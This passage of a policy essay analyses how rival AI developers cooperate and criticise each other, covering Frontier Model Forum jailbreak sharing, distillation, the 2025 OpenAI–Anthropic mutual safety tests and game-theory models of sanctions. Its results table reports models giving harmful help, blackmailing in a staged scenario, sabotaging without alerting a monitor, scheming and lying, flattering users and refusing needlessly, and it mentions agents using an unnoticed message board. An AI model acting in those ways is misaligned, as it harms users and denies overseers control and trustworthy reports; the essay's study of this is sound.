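The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to warn one another about certain dangers. The agreement is voluntary and at first covered only members, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

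Members can tell one another about weaknesses in models, such as a new jailbreak, which is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards. They can pass on details of people trying to break into a model or manipulate it. They can also share what they know about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking, autonomous action or help with biological weapons.

The rules also limit what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including strengthening safeguards, designing safety tests, planning for incidents and fixing the recipient's own security holes. A company would break these limits if it used a rival's confidential report of a weakness to attack that rival publicly or to make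 its own product more capable.

This design meets most of the 2019 conditions. Exposure is low because members share jailbreaks but not their models. Members have a shared upside and a shared downside because a jailbreak that works on one company's model will often work on another's. The gain from cheating is modest. A member that takes warnings without offering any saves some effort, and learning that a rival's model has acquired a dangerous capability is also commercially useful.

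The arrangement still needs some trust, because a member can test a jailbreak that others share but can't tell what they have withheld. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm.

Outsiders can check almost nothing about what members of the Frontier Model Forum share with each other. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. The update gave no quantities and did not name the company behind any contribution. The full agreement isn't public either, as a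 participant in an online discussion pointed out, so it's hard to tell whether or how members enforce it.

Sharing also depends on a company understanding what it has seen. The forum's May 2026 paper recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings that fall below the threshold for a formal report. The agents' message board that one of OpenAI's teams noticed later that month was the sort of early sign other developers would have wanted to hear about, but OpenAI's leaders missed its importance.

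The arrangement has at least outlasted some bad quarrels. The February update came eight days after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. In June, less than two months after Denise Dresser's memo about Anthropic leaked, the forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that all six members were party to the agreement (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). But remaining a member demands little of a company, so this doesn't show that the companies were sharing as freely as before. xAI was not one of the six, although in February the forum said it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

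**Copying through outputs.** The most widely reported use of the forum in 2026 was against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* uses "adversarial" for copying that is often covert and in breach of the original developer's terms. The copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Such copying is hard to detect because each request can look innocent. A customer who asks a model to show its reasoning on a hard science problem may be a student or may be collecting training data.

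Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect copying by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a longer version of the report, said that Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment. It also cited an anonymous source who said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation was costing Silicon Valley's laboratories billions of dollars in annual profit.

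Meserole told Congress that when developers release distilled models openly, criminals and hostile states can use them without worrying about safeguards. That risk is a real safety reason to act, but the companies had at least as good a commercial reason, since the copies could take their customers.

Working together against distillation protected the profits of all three companies, and only a competitor outside the group stood to lose, so the case is a poor guide to whether rivals will cooperate when safety costs them money. Antitrust law partly determines how far companies may cooperate against a competitor. The case does show that rivals can cooperate despite personal hostility. In a commentary on the dispute, Fudan University noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought to cooperate despite the well-known tension between their chief executives. Dresser wrote her memo six days after Bloomberg's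 report.

### Testing each other's models

In reciprocal testing, developers look for faults in each other's models. This is more uncomfortable than swapping warnings, because each side knows the other will find faults and may publish them. OpenAI and Anthropic tried it in the early summer of 2025, and both published their reports on 27 August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which worked through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

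The access terms kept the risk to each company low. All the models were already public (GPT-5 came out too late to be included), and the testers used the same programming interface as paying developers. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models that would otherwise have blocked the tests. The companies also exchanged results before publication to make serious misunderstandings less likely. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it had to leave out tests that relied on it, whereas OpenAI (2025) could quote Claude's reasoning at length.

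Anthropic got most of its results from roughly 1,000 simulated conversations and 250 longer ones. One version of Claude played the user and another scored the replies, usually without being told which model had produced them. OpenAI mainly used its existing internal tests.

| What the test looked for | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with bombs, drugs and planning attacks, often after a simple direct request. Opus 4 did some of the same but resisted more. Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. |
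| Needless refusals | Anthropic | o3 did worst, with high scores in about 4% of conversations, against under 1% for Sonnet 4. |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage apparent delusions. |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3 did it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, in a modified version that allows no direct comparison with Claude. |
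| Sabotage without alerting a monitor | Anthropic | The Claude models succeeded much more often, mostly because they handled the test's tools better. |
| Guarding a secret password | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models scored below o3 and o4-mini, though mistakes by the automatic grader explained most of the gap on one large test. |
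| Factual questions without web search | OpenAI | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. o3 gave more correct answers and also more false ones. |
| Scheming (breaking rules and lying about it) | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 with its reasoning switched on and o4-mini did poorly. |

Both companies have since replaced all six models, so these results don't describe their current ones. The results are also less precise than they look. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had designed nearly all of its 13 scheming scenarios to make its own smaller reasoning models fail, which could have made Claude look better than it was. Anthropic's report is also inconsistent about o4-mini. Its summary rates o4-mini, like o3, as well behaved as Claude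 or better, but a later passage groups it with the GPT models that did worse on misuse.

Even so, the exercise worked as public criticism. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had gone along with requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons "with little resistance". That is more damaging than most of what the two companies have said about each other in advertisements and memos. OpenAI nevertheless thanked Anthropic's researchers and wrote that AI laboratories should keep holding each other accountable. It had seen the findings in advance, had published its own about Claude, and could check Anthropic's findings by running similar tests on its own models.

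**The access dispute.** A company testing a rival's model for faults can also study how well it writes code. Anthropic accused OpenAI of something close to this on 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the reports came out. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. An Anthropic spokesman said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that it was industry standard to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety.

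Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This was sensible, because it let Anthropic punish what it saw as commercial misuse without blocking safety work. But permitted and prohibited uses may be hard to tell apart. OpenAI could test how well Claude writes code either as a benchmark or for product research, and Anthropic would see mostly the same requests in both cases.

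Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* describes the joint exercise as intriguing because Anthropic had barred OpenAI earlier in the month. The dispute was not a very hard test of cooperation, because Anthropic had finished its testing in early July. The companies mostly had to publish work they had already done, and backing out would have embarrassed whichever company did it.

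A second round would have been better evidence, but none between the two companies had come to light by December 2026. Relations between them became much worse, which may be part of the reason, but Bowman and colleagues had already predicted that such exercises would remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because close coordination took a lot of organising and required expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought that publishing the tests for anyone to run would be easier to scale up. OpenAI was keener, and suggested that standardised software would make future rounds easier.

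A later quarrel ended better. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had bought, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Musk had by then sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost. In early December OpenAI reversed its decision, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, under a new agreement with stronger protections on SpaceX's use of the models and their outputs. This was a sale rather than safety cooperation, and OpenAI presumably wanted the money, but the two companies reached an agreement without first becoming friends. In the 2019 paper's terms, the new protections reduced the advantage SpaceX could gain by misusing its access.

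### Joint policy positions

Companies that take a joint position on policy give up some freedom to lobby for themselves. They also lose a chance to stand out, which matters to a company that markets itself as the careful one. Anyone can see who signed a letter, but not what each signatory tells officials in private. A partner could therefore take credit for the public position while lobbying against it. It could also leave when the position became unpopular and let the others take the blame.

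In July 2026 such a position formed but did not last. Kimi K3, a strong new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had alarmed officials in Washington. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that senior members of the Trump administration described distillation by Chinese companies as "stealing", and that the administration was considering sanctions. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted more scrutiny of open-weight models. But when an industry letter supporting such models circulated, Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign.

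OpenAI could support open-weight models in general and still want the government to examine the most dangerous ones without contradicting itself. It had also released open-weight models of its own, so the two companies never had the same amount at stake. Anthropic's confrontational style, which Axios blamed for part of its isolation that summer, may have made the others less willing to accommodate it. But the difference in their businesses is enough to explain the split without hostility.

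The July alignment clearly met only one of the 2019 conditions, shared downside, since both companies could suffer if a cheap model without safeguards became widely available. The upside was uneven because restrictions would have affected Anthropic very little. Exposure was high for whichever company ended up alone. The advantage of joining the majority was considerable because signatories could present themselves as friends of open development.

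The split does not appear to have damaged the information-sharing agreement, and the Frontier Model Forum's rules may have helped. Meserole told Congress that the forum has a policy against lobbying, and he declined to argue for specific measures. Its members therefore don't have to settle their disagreement about open-weight models there before sharing information about new jailbreaks.

The split also did not prevent new joint projects. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government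 oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. If the body could make members follow its standards, joining it would be a greater commitment than signing a letter. Much would depend on whether it could penalise one of its founders.

### Common limits on development

A common limit on development would require a company to hold back its main product while trusting its competitors to do the same. A rival that secretly kept training could come out months ahead, and the others might learn of it only when the new model appeared. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August 2026 all the frontier developers had signed a letter endorsing "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A limit lacks the low exposure and low advantage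 that let the two companies exchange jailbreaks while they traded insults. Unless the companies can check one another's training, a limit would depend largely on trust, and an attack on a rival's honesty could do far more harm to it than to any of OpenAI and Anthropic's joint work so far.

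## The argument that criticism enforces safety standards

A company that agrees to hold back has to worry that its rivals will agree too and then hurry in secret. Public criticism might reduce this worry by making it more expensive to hurry. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers will keep taking care only if cutting corners costs them something.
2. Regulators impose too little of that cost.
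3. Public criticism imposes some of it.
4. Rivals have the expertise to spot violations that other people would miss.
5. So criticism from rivals supports cooperation on safety.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, which is that critics mostly go after the companies that deserve it.

### Criticism in a repeated game

When two developers play the prisoner's dilemma once, both cut corners. But real developers release one model after another, and a company that cheats in one round may lose its rival's cooperation in the next. In theory, that risk can keep both careful without outside penalties. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *12.4 The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* contrasts this result with the usual view that people who share a fishery or a forest need sanctions. The result holds only if the players cooperate with those who cooperate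 and expect to keep meeting.

Suppose each developer takes care until the other cuts corners, and from then on cuts corners itself. The discount factor, δ, is today's value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is low for a company that is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. With the same payoffs as before (*T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1), a developer that always takes care gets 3 a round, while one that cuts corners gets 5 once and 1 a round afterwards. Taking care is at least as good as cutting corners when δ is 0.5 or more.

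The model can be extended with a critic, whose criticism reduces a corner-cutting developer's payoff by *c* in every round. The critic also wrongly criticises a careful developer with probability *q*.

- Always taking care brings *R* − *qc* a round, which adds up to (*R* − *qc*) / (1 − δ).
- Cutting corners brings *T* − *c* at once and *P* − *c* in every later round, which adds up to *T* − *c* + δ(*P* − *c*) / (1 − δ).

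Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that taking care is at least as good when *R* − *qc* ≥ *T* − *c* − δ(*T* − *P*), or

δ ≥ (*T* − *R* − *c*(1 − *q*)) / (*T* − *P*).

If *c* is 1 and the critic never makes a mistake, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so even much less patient companies will take care. If the critic wrongly attacks careful developers half the time, the threshold is 0.375. If it attacks everyone, the threshold returns to 0.5, the same as without criticism, because a developer can't avoid criticism by behaving well. In this model, criticism helps only if it distinguishes good conduct from bad, and its harshness matters only when it does so.

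Critics also miss some violations. If they criticise a violator with probability *d*, then (1 − *q*) in the formula becomes (*d* − *q*). The table shows invented examples, all with *c* = 1.

| Critic | Criticises violators | Criticises careful developers | Lowest δ that sustains care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Never wrong | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Rival making charges that are hard to check | 90% | 60% | 0.43 |
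| Rival making charges that are easy to check | 90% | 15% | 0.31 |
| Cautious independent tester | 60% | 5% | 0.36 |

A rival that makes only checkable charges does slightly better here than the independent tester, because it criticises more of the real violations. This assumes that every criticism does the same damage, but people believe the tester more, so its criticism probably does more. A critic that attacked careful developers more often than careless ones would push the threshold above 0.5 and make things worse.

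Criticism also appears to be unnecessary in many cases under this model. If a round lasts a few months, an ordinary business should value the next round at far more than half of the present one, and it would take care without any critic. Criticism makes a difference to companies with a δ between 0.25 and 0.5. A developer might be that impatient if it feared running out of money, or if it believed that whoever was ahead in the next year or two would stay ahead for good. Some people in AI believe this, so the argument for criticism is stronger in AI than in an industry such as washing machine manufacturing.

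### Experiments with fines and disapproval

The model assumes that people will bother to sanction each other and that the sanctions will change behaviour. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested both assumptions on 112 students in Zurich.

The students played in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4. A student who cared only about money would contribute nothing. Every student played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could pay to fine one another after seeing what each member had contributed. One penalty point cost the punisher 1 token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. Ten points cost 30 tokens and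 took away all of them.

Fining someone is a waste of money for a selfish player in this set-up, but the students did it anyway, and contributions rose sharply. In groups that stayed together, the average contribution in the last round was 18.2 tokens with fines and 3.2 without. The further a student's contribution was below the average of the others, the heavier the fines, and students who contributed more than the average received few. In the groups that stayed together, students who were fined after holding something back raised their contribution in the next round 89% of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

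In the stable groups, the option to impose fines lowered total earnings for the first three rounds but raised them by about 20% by the last. In groups whose members changed every round, it raised earnings only in the final two rounds. A short experiment, or a short race between developers, might have ended before the later gains made up for the early losses.

In a longer version of the same paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) pointed out that without fines, a cooperative person can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts the other cooperative people. Similarly, an AI developer in the repeated game that doesn't criticise a careless rival can punish it only by becoming careless too, which would be a terrible way to enforce safety standards. Criticism at least falls on the company that broke the standards, and this is probably the best reason to want some kind of sanction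 even if patient companies could manage without one.

But public criticism usually only expresses disapproval, and the target loses money only if other people act on it. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, tested whether disapproval works by itself. Students at Purdue University in the United States and at a university in Lyon played the same game for ten rounds without sanctions, ten with them and ten without them again. Members of some groups could fine each other, while members of other groups could only give each other 0 to 10 points to show how much they disapproved of each person's contribution. These points cost nobody any money.

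| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without sanctions | With sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Fines, changing groups (Fehr and Gächter) | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Fines, stable groups (Fehr and Gächter) | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fines, stable groups (Masclet and colleagues) | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Disapproval only, stable groups (Masclet and colleagues) | 6.6 | 9.0 |

For the experiment by Masclet and colleagues, the column without sanctions shows the average of the first ten rounds. Disapproval worked about as well as fines for five rounds, after which fines worked better. Earnings were similar under both systems because disapproval, unlike fines, destroyed no money. When the sanctions stopped, contributions fell in all 23 stable groups, so neither kind of sanction had taught people to cooperate without it.

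Disapproval had less effect when students met new people every round, and contributions then averaged only 5.0 tokens. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where the same few companies deal with each other for years. It is less encouraging that students who received disapproval points tended to raise their next contribution only if they got more than 15 of the possible 30. That took at least two members, because each could give no more than 10. With fines, one point was usually enough. Masclet and colleagues, who were cautious about cause and effect, suggested that disapproval may change people's behaviour only when they can see some agreement that they have fallen short. If this is right, one company's complaint about one rival will achieve little. Complaints from researchers at two competing companies, like those about xAI's missing safety report, should work better.

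These experiments support the premise that criticism penalises its target, but they were run in unusually favourable conditions. The students knew exactly how much everyone had contributed, so they were unlikely to punish anyone by mistake. They couldn't win customers by disapproving of each other. They also couldn't tell who had sanctioned them, which made it hard to retaliate, whereas AI companies nearly always know who has criticised them.

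### What regulators miss and what rivals can see

The premise about regulators is mostly right for the United States in 2026. By early November, the FTC had taken no legal action over the summer's incidents. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing. It would also place independent evaluators inside the companies, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the development of the most capable models. The proposal suggests that the law did not already require all of these measures. Still, the FTC's demands for documents and testimony took up the companies' time and worried them, so criticism adds to an existing penalty.

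Commercial pressure pushes in the opposite direction. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays an argument that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns, so even a company founded to be careful comes under pressure to behave like any other. If so, a little embarrassment won't be enough to hold companies to their commitments, and *c* has to be large enough to matter to investors.

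Rivals have relevant expertise. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 needed people who knew how such models go wrong. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has publicly criticised Anthropic for using weak tests to rule out that a model could do dangerous amounts of AI research. Most journalists would have struggled to notice such a weakness.

But expertise is of little use to a critic who can't see what happened. OpenAI's own leaders didn't understand what their agents were doing on the improvised message board, and Anthropic had no chance of finding out. Competitors can add most when the evidence is public but technical, such as when a safety report draws a strong conclusion from a poor test. They can add very little on training speed, internal use of models or security inside a laboratory. Regulators also see little of these areas, which are where a joint slowdown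 would most need enforcement.

AI companies have a commercial reason to study each other closely, even though monitoring usually goes unrewarded because everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, found that some had solved this problem by making monitoring useful to the monitor. Rosano reproduces passages from her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* about irrigation systems in which farmers take turns and watch each other as a by-product of wanting full use of their own turns. In some communities, whoever catches a rule-breaker also gains prestige. Unlike a farmer, who gets no extra water by wrongly accusing a careful neighbour, an AI company may well gain customers by unfairly attacking a careful rival. Competition therefore encourages developers to catch more violations but also to make more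 false charges, and in the repeated game these two effects can cancel out.

### Graduated sanctions

Ostrom also found that communities with long-lasting rules often started with a very small penalty and increased it for repeated or serious offences. She later wrote, in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), that this finding had puzzled her. The economics of crime had taught her that a penalty must outweigh the gain from breaking the rule, but the first penalty was often far too low for that.

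She explained that the first sanction mostly conveys information. The offender learns that somebody noticed, so others would probably get caught too. They also learn that the community still trusts them and wants only a token acknowledgement. This matters because people sometimes break rules by accident or in an emergency. Ignoring the offence would be risky, since people who cooperate only if others do might stop.

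In AI, this would mean starting with a private message to the rival's safety team. If nothing changed, the critic could publish a technical note, and only later accuse the rival publicly by name or complain to a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic did something like the first step in 2025 when they showed each other their test results before publishing them. The Super Bowl advertisements skipped all the early steps, and the companies had never agreed any rule about advertising. A private first step also reduces *q*, because the accused company can correct a mistake before the public hears about it.

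Graduated sanctions were one of eight features that Ostrom identified in communities whose rules had lasted, and she argued that several of these features reinforce each other. In such communities, it is clear who may use the resource. Users help to make the rules, and what they contribute is in proportion to what they gain. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users, and there is a quick, cheap way to settle disputes. Governments accept the users' right to organise.

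Frontier developers meet few of these conditions. Each wrote its own safety policy, so a company can break a rival's rules without breaking its own. They have no monitor that all of them accept. They also have no quick and easy way to resolve disputes about whether a safety test was good enough, so they argue about it on X. xAI is outside the Frontier Model Forum, which makes it unclear who belongs to the community. Publishing a safety report with a new model comes closer than most practices to being a shared rule, which may be why criticism about missing reports has been relatively effective. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could meet several of the missing conditions if it gets the power to investigate its founders.

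The evidence for Ostrom's features is fairly good in the settings she studied. Her student Michael Cox reviewed 33 papers that tested them, and 24 were moderately or highly supportive, while five were negative. The papers examined which features mattered in each place, but the count records only one overall verdict for each paper, and the papers dealt with resources such as forests, pastures, fisheries and irrigation. The count is therefore little help in judging how much graduated sanctions would achieve, without the other features, among a handful of very large companies.

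### How the race to the top works

Anthropic's preferred theory of influence relies much less on blame. It calls this theory the race to the top, and Amodei stressed that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The aim is to make rivals want to adopt safer practices. In his account it works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, X, which shows that a company can do X and stay in business.
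2. Some job candidates prefer Anthropic because of X.
3. When such a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X".
4. Those companies want to hire the same sort of people, so they become more interested in X.

Amodei wrote that other companies become much more interested "almost without fail" once a few candidates have said this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also described two routes that don't depend on competition for staff. Other companies can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and the company's detailed risk analyses can help the public oversee the whole industry.

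The candidate's remark is a mild criticism, since it implies that the other company lacks X. It is a good one by the standards of the repeated game, because it concerns a specific practice and the company loses an engineer it wanted. A company that already does X is unlikely to hear it, so *q* is low. The candidate has also given up a job offer, which makes the message more believable than an advertisement. Because the message is private, the company can adopt X without publicly admitting that it was wrong. The weakness is that Amodei asks people to say it, so a recruiter who has read his essay may reasonably wonder whether the candidate really turned the offer down over X or over salary.

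Amodei conceded that the race to the top works better for the leading company, because a leader has more influence over the others, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on this tension, adds that rivals may become less willing to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor for revenue and contracts. But a company that is losing staff and customers to Anthropic also has more reason to find out what attracts them, even if its leaders may hate to be seen copying Anthropic.

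Some evidence suggests that staff and customers do move towards Anthropic. In *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, Nolan (2025) called the competition for talent one-sided. Two months later, Amodei said on a podcast that fewer people at Anthropic than at other companies had accepted Meta's enormous pay offers (Fortune, 2025). Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, found that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win large business customers. Those customers may mainly want a reliable model that won't embarrass them, which overlaps only partly with preventing a catastrophe.

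The race to the top also requires rivals to respond by becoming safer. Nolan's article described rivals instead offering very high pay and imposing strict non-compete terms to stop researchers from leaving. A company can keep its researchers this way without changing any safety practice. Amodei's claim about rivals' growing interest in X rests on his own observation, and he named neither the companies nor any example of X.

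### Whether rivals copied Anthropic's safety policy

The best-known example of possible copying is the safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI released theirs in February 2025.

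The order of publication fits the race to the top, and the documents share a basic structure. But governments were also pressing companies to publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies that included Meta and xAI promised to publish such frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta and xAI both published on that schedule. *Two Anthropics* suggests that some of the similarity between the frameworks may come from large laboratories facing the same regulatory pressure, and calls the race-to-the-top claim "harder to falsify than it looks".

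OpenAI's framework is better evidence for copying because it appeared only three months after Anthropic's and before the Seoul promise. But OpenAI had people working on the same problem, and three months is a short time to develop a framework from nothing. Governments may also have got the idea for the Seoul promise partly from Anthropic. In that case Anthropic influenced Meta and xAI through officials, and the theory about recruits and customers would explain little of that influence. My best reading of the dates is that Anthropic's example helped create the standard and government pressure helped spread it, though nobody has run the comparison that could separate the two.

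Copying a document is also easier than copying the conduct it describes. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explained that the old policy tied each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. According to its contents page, the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A rival that had copied the 2023 policy in full would now have a stricter rule on pausing than Anthropic does, and it could follow Anthropic again by dropping that rule.

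### Praise and example without criticism

In the repeated game, praise can have the same effect as criticism. If a careful developer gains *b* from praise in every round and a careless one gains nothing, the threshold becomes (*T* − *R* − *b*) / (*T* − *P*). With *b* = 1 it is 0.25, the same as for perfectly accurate criticism with *c* = 1. Praise also has to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because a company praised for a glossy but empty safety report has no reason to write a better one.

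Companies have a commercial reason to criticise their rivals too much and praise them too little. Praise from a rival is therefore rare but unusually believable, as when Anthropic reported that an OpenAI model had done better than its own in safety tests. Groups may not have to choose between criticism and praise. Masclet and colleagues cite work by Sefton, Shupp and Walker in which groups contributed most when members could both reward and fine each other. Those rewards were money, so the result is only indirect evidence about praise.

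Setting an example also works only if others can see it. In 2022 Anthropic held back the first version of Claude. Amodei later called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said he had wanted to avoid starting an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). But Anthropic's rivals had heard only rumours of the model, and those rumours reportedly made Altman hurry. A public announcement might have set a better example, or it might have made OpenAI hurry even more.

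Setting an example works best for practices that attract staff or customers and are inexpensive to adopt. It is less effective when a practice is expensive and outsiders can't see it, or when a company doesn't much mind losing the people who care about the practice. xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report even though several competitors had already published their own.

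## The argument that criticism damages cooperation

Public criticism may be the only pressure a careful developer has left when rivals ignore its good example, but it can also backfire. The target may retaliate, or the critic may have misread what the target did. An insult may make the target less willing to cooperate even if the complaint behind it was fair. The public may also come to trust every developer less.

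### Retaliation

Fehr and Gächter's students could fine free riders with little risk of retaliation because they did so anonymously. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, tested what happens when people who are fined can retaliate against whoever fined them. Cooperative students became less willing to fine free riders, and cooperation broke down. Groups earned less than groups that had no fines. Targets retaliated against only about a quarter of the fines, so the threat of retaliation caused much of the damage.

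*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, shows how this happened, although its figures may differ from the published ones. Sixty students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played the game that Fehr and Gächter had used. After the fines, each student learned who had fined them and could pay to fine those people back. In the groups that stayed together, contributions averaged 3.5 tokens without fines and 8.4 with fines and retaliation. But contributions fell over time, and in the last round they averaged only 2.7. Three comparison groups that could fine but not retaliate averaged 14.8.

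Students in the stable groups fined each other less often than Fehr and Gächter's students had, even though there was more free riding to punish. The fines were also less effective. Only 30% of the students who were fined raised their next contribution, compared with 89% in the original experiment. In one group, three students contributed all 20 tokens for most of the game, while the fourth never contributed more than 13. The three rarely used fines, and from the seventh round they cut their own contributions substantially.

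People may also punish those who behave well. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same kind of game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Each group played ten rounds with fines and ten without, and the target of a fine lost three tokens for every token the punisher spent. A fine counted as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Students in different cities were fairly similar in how they fined free riders, but varied widely in how much they fined cooperators. The table shows seven of the cities, from the least antisocial punishment to the most.

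| City | Average contribution without fines | Average contribution with fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Across all 16 cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90. Fines raised contributions in 11 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. Revenge seems to explain much of the antisocial punishment. Students fined in one round fined cooperators more in the next, even though they couldn't see who had fined them, presumably because they guessed that the highest contributors were the most likely to have done it. Herrmann and colleagues also mention that low contributors may resent people who make them look bad. A company that advertises its own caution should probably expect some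 of this resentment.

Antisocial punishment was worse in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. This is a problem for the enforcement argument, which relies on criticism to make up for weak regulation. If these results carry over to companies, criticism works best where regulation is already strong, whereas AI developers in 2026 have few binding rules or agreed standards. But the evidence is a correlation across 16 groups of students, and the countries differ in many other ways.

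AI companies don't behave like the frightened students, which is the best reply to the retaliation argument. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept criticising each other through a year of reprisals, most of them only verbal. An unfair reprisal can also harm the company that makes it. *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) treated avenging a fine separately from punishing other people for how they use fines. If everyone can see who punished whom and anyone can respond, bystanders can punish those who retaliate unfairly, and sanctions may survive. AI companies fight largely in public, so customers and journalists can act as those bystanders.

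This reply is weaker when the critic needs something from the company it criticises. Anthropic has agreed to rent computing power from SpaceXAI, so a quarrel over xAI's safety record could now have far worse consequences for it than an angry post. The companies had no such agreement when an Anthropic researcher criticised xAI's missing safety report in 2025. If Anthropic's staff have held back criticism since then, outsiders would have trouble noticing.

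### Misreading a rival's move

Retaliation is worse when it responds to an offence that never happened. In tit-for-tat, a simple strategy for repeated games, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who follow it can cooperate indefinitely, but they handle mistakes badly.

Suppose developers A and B play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with the same payoffs. In round 2, A cuts corners by accident.

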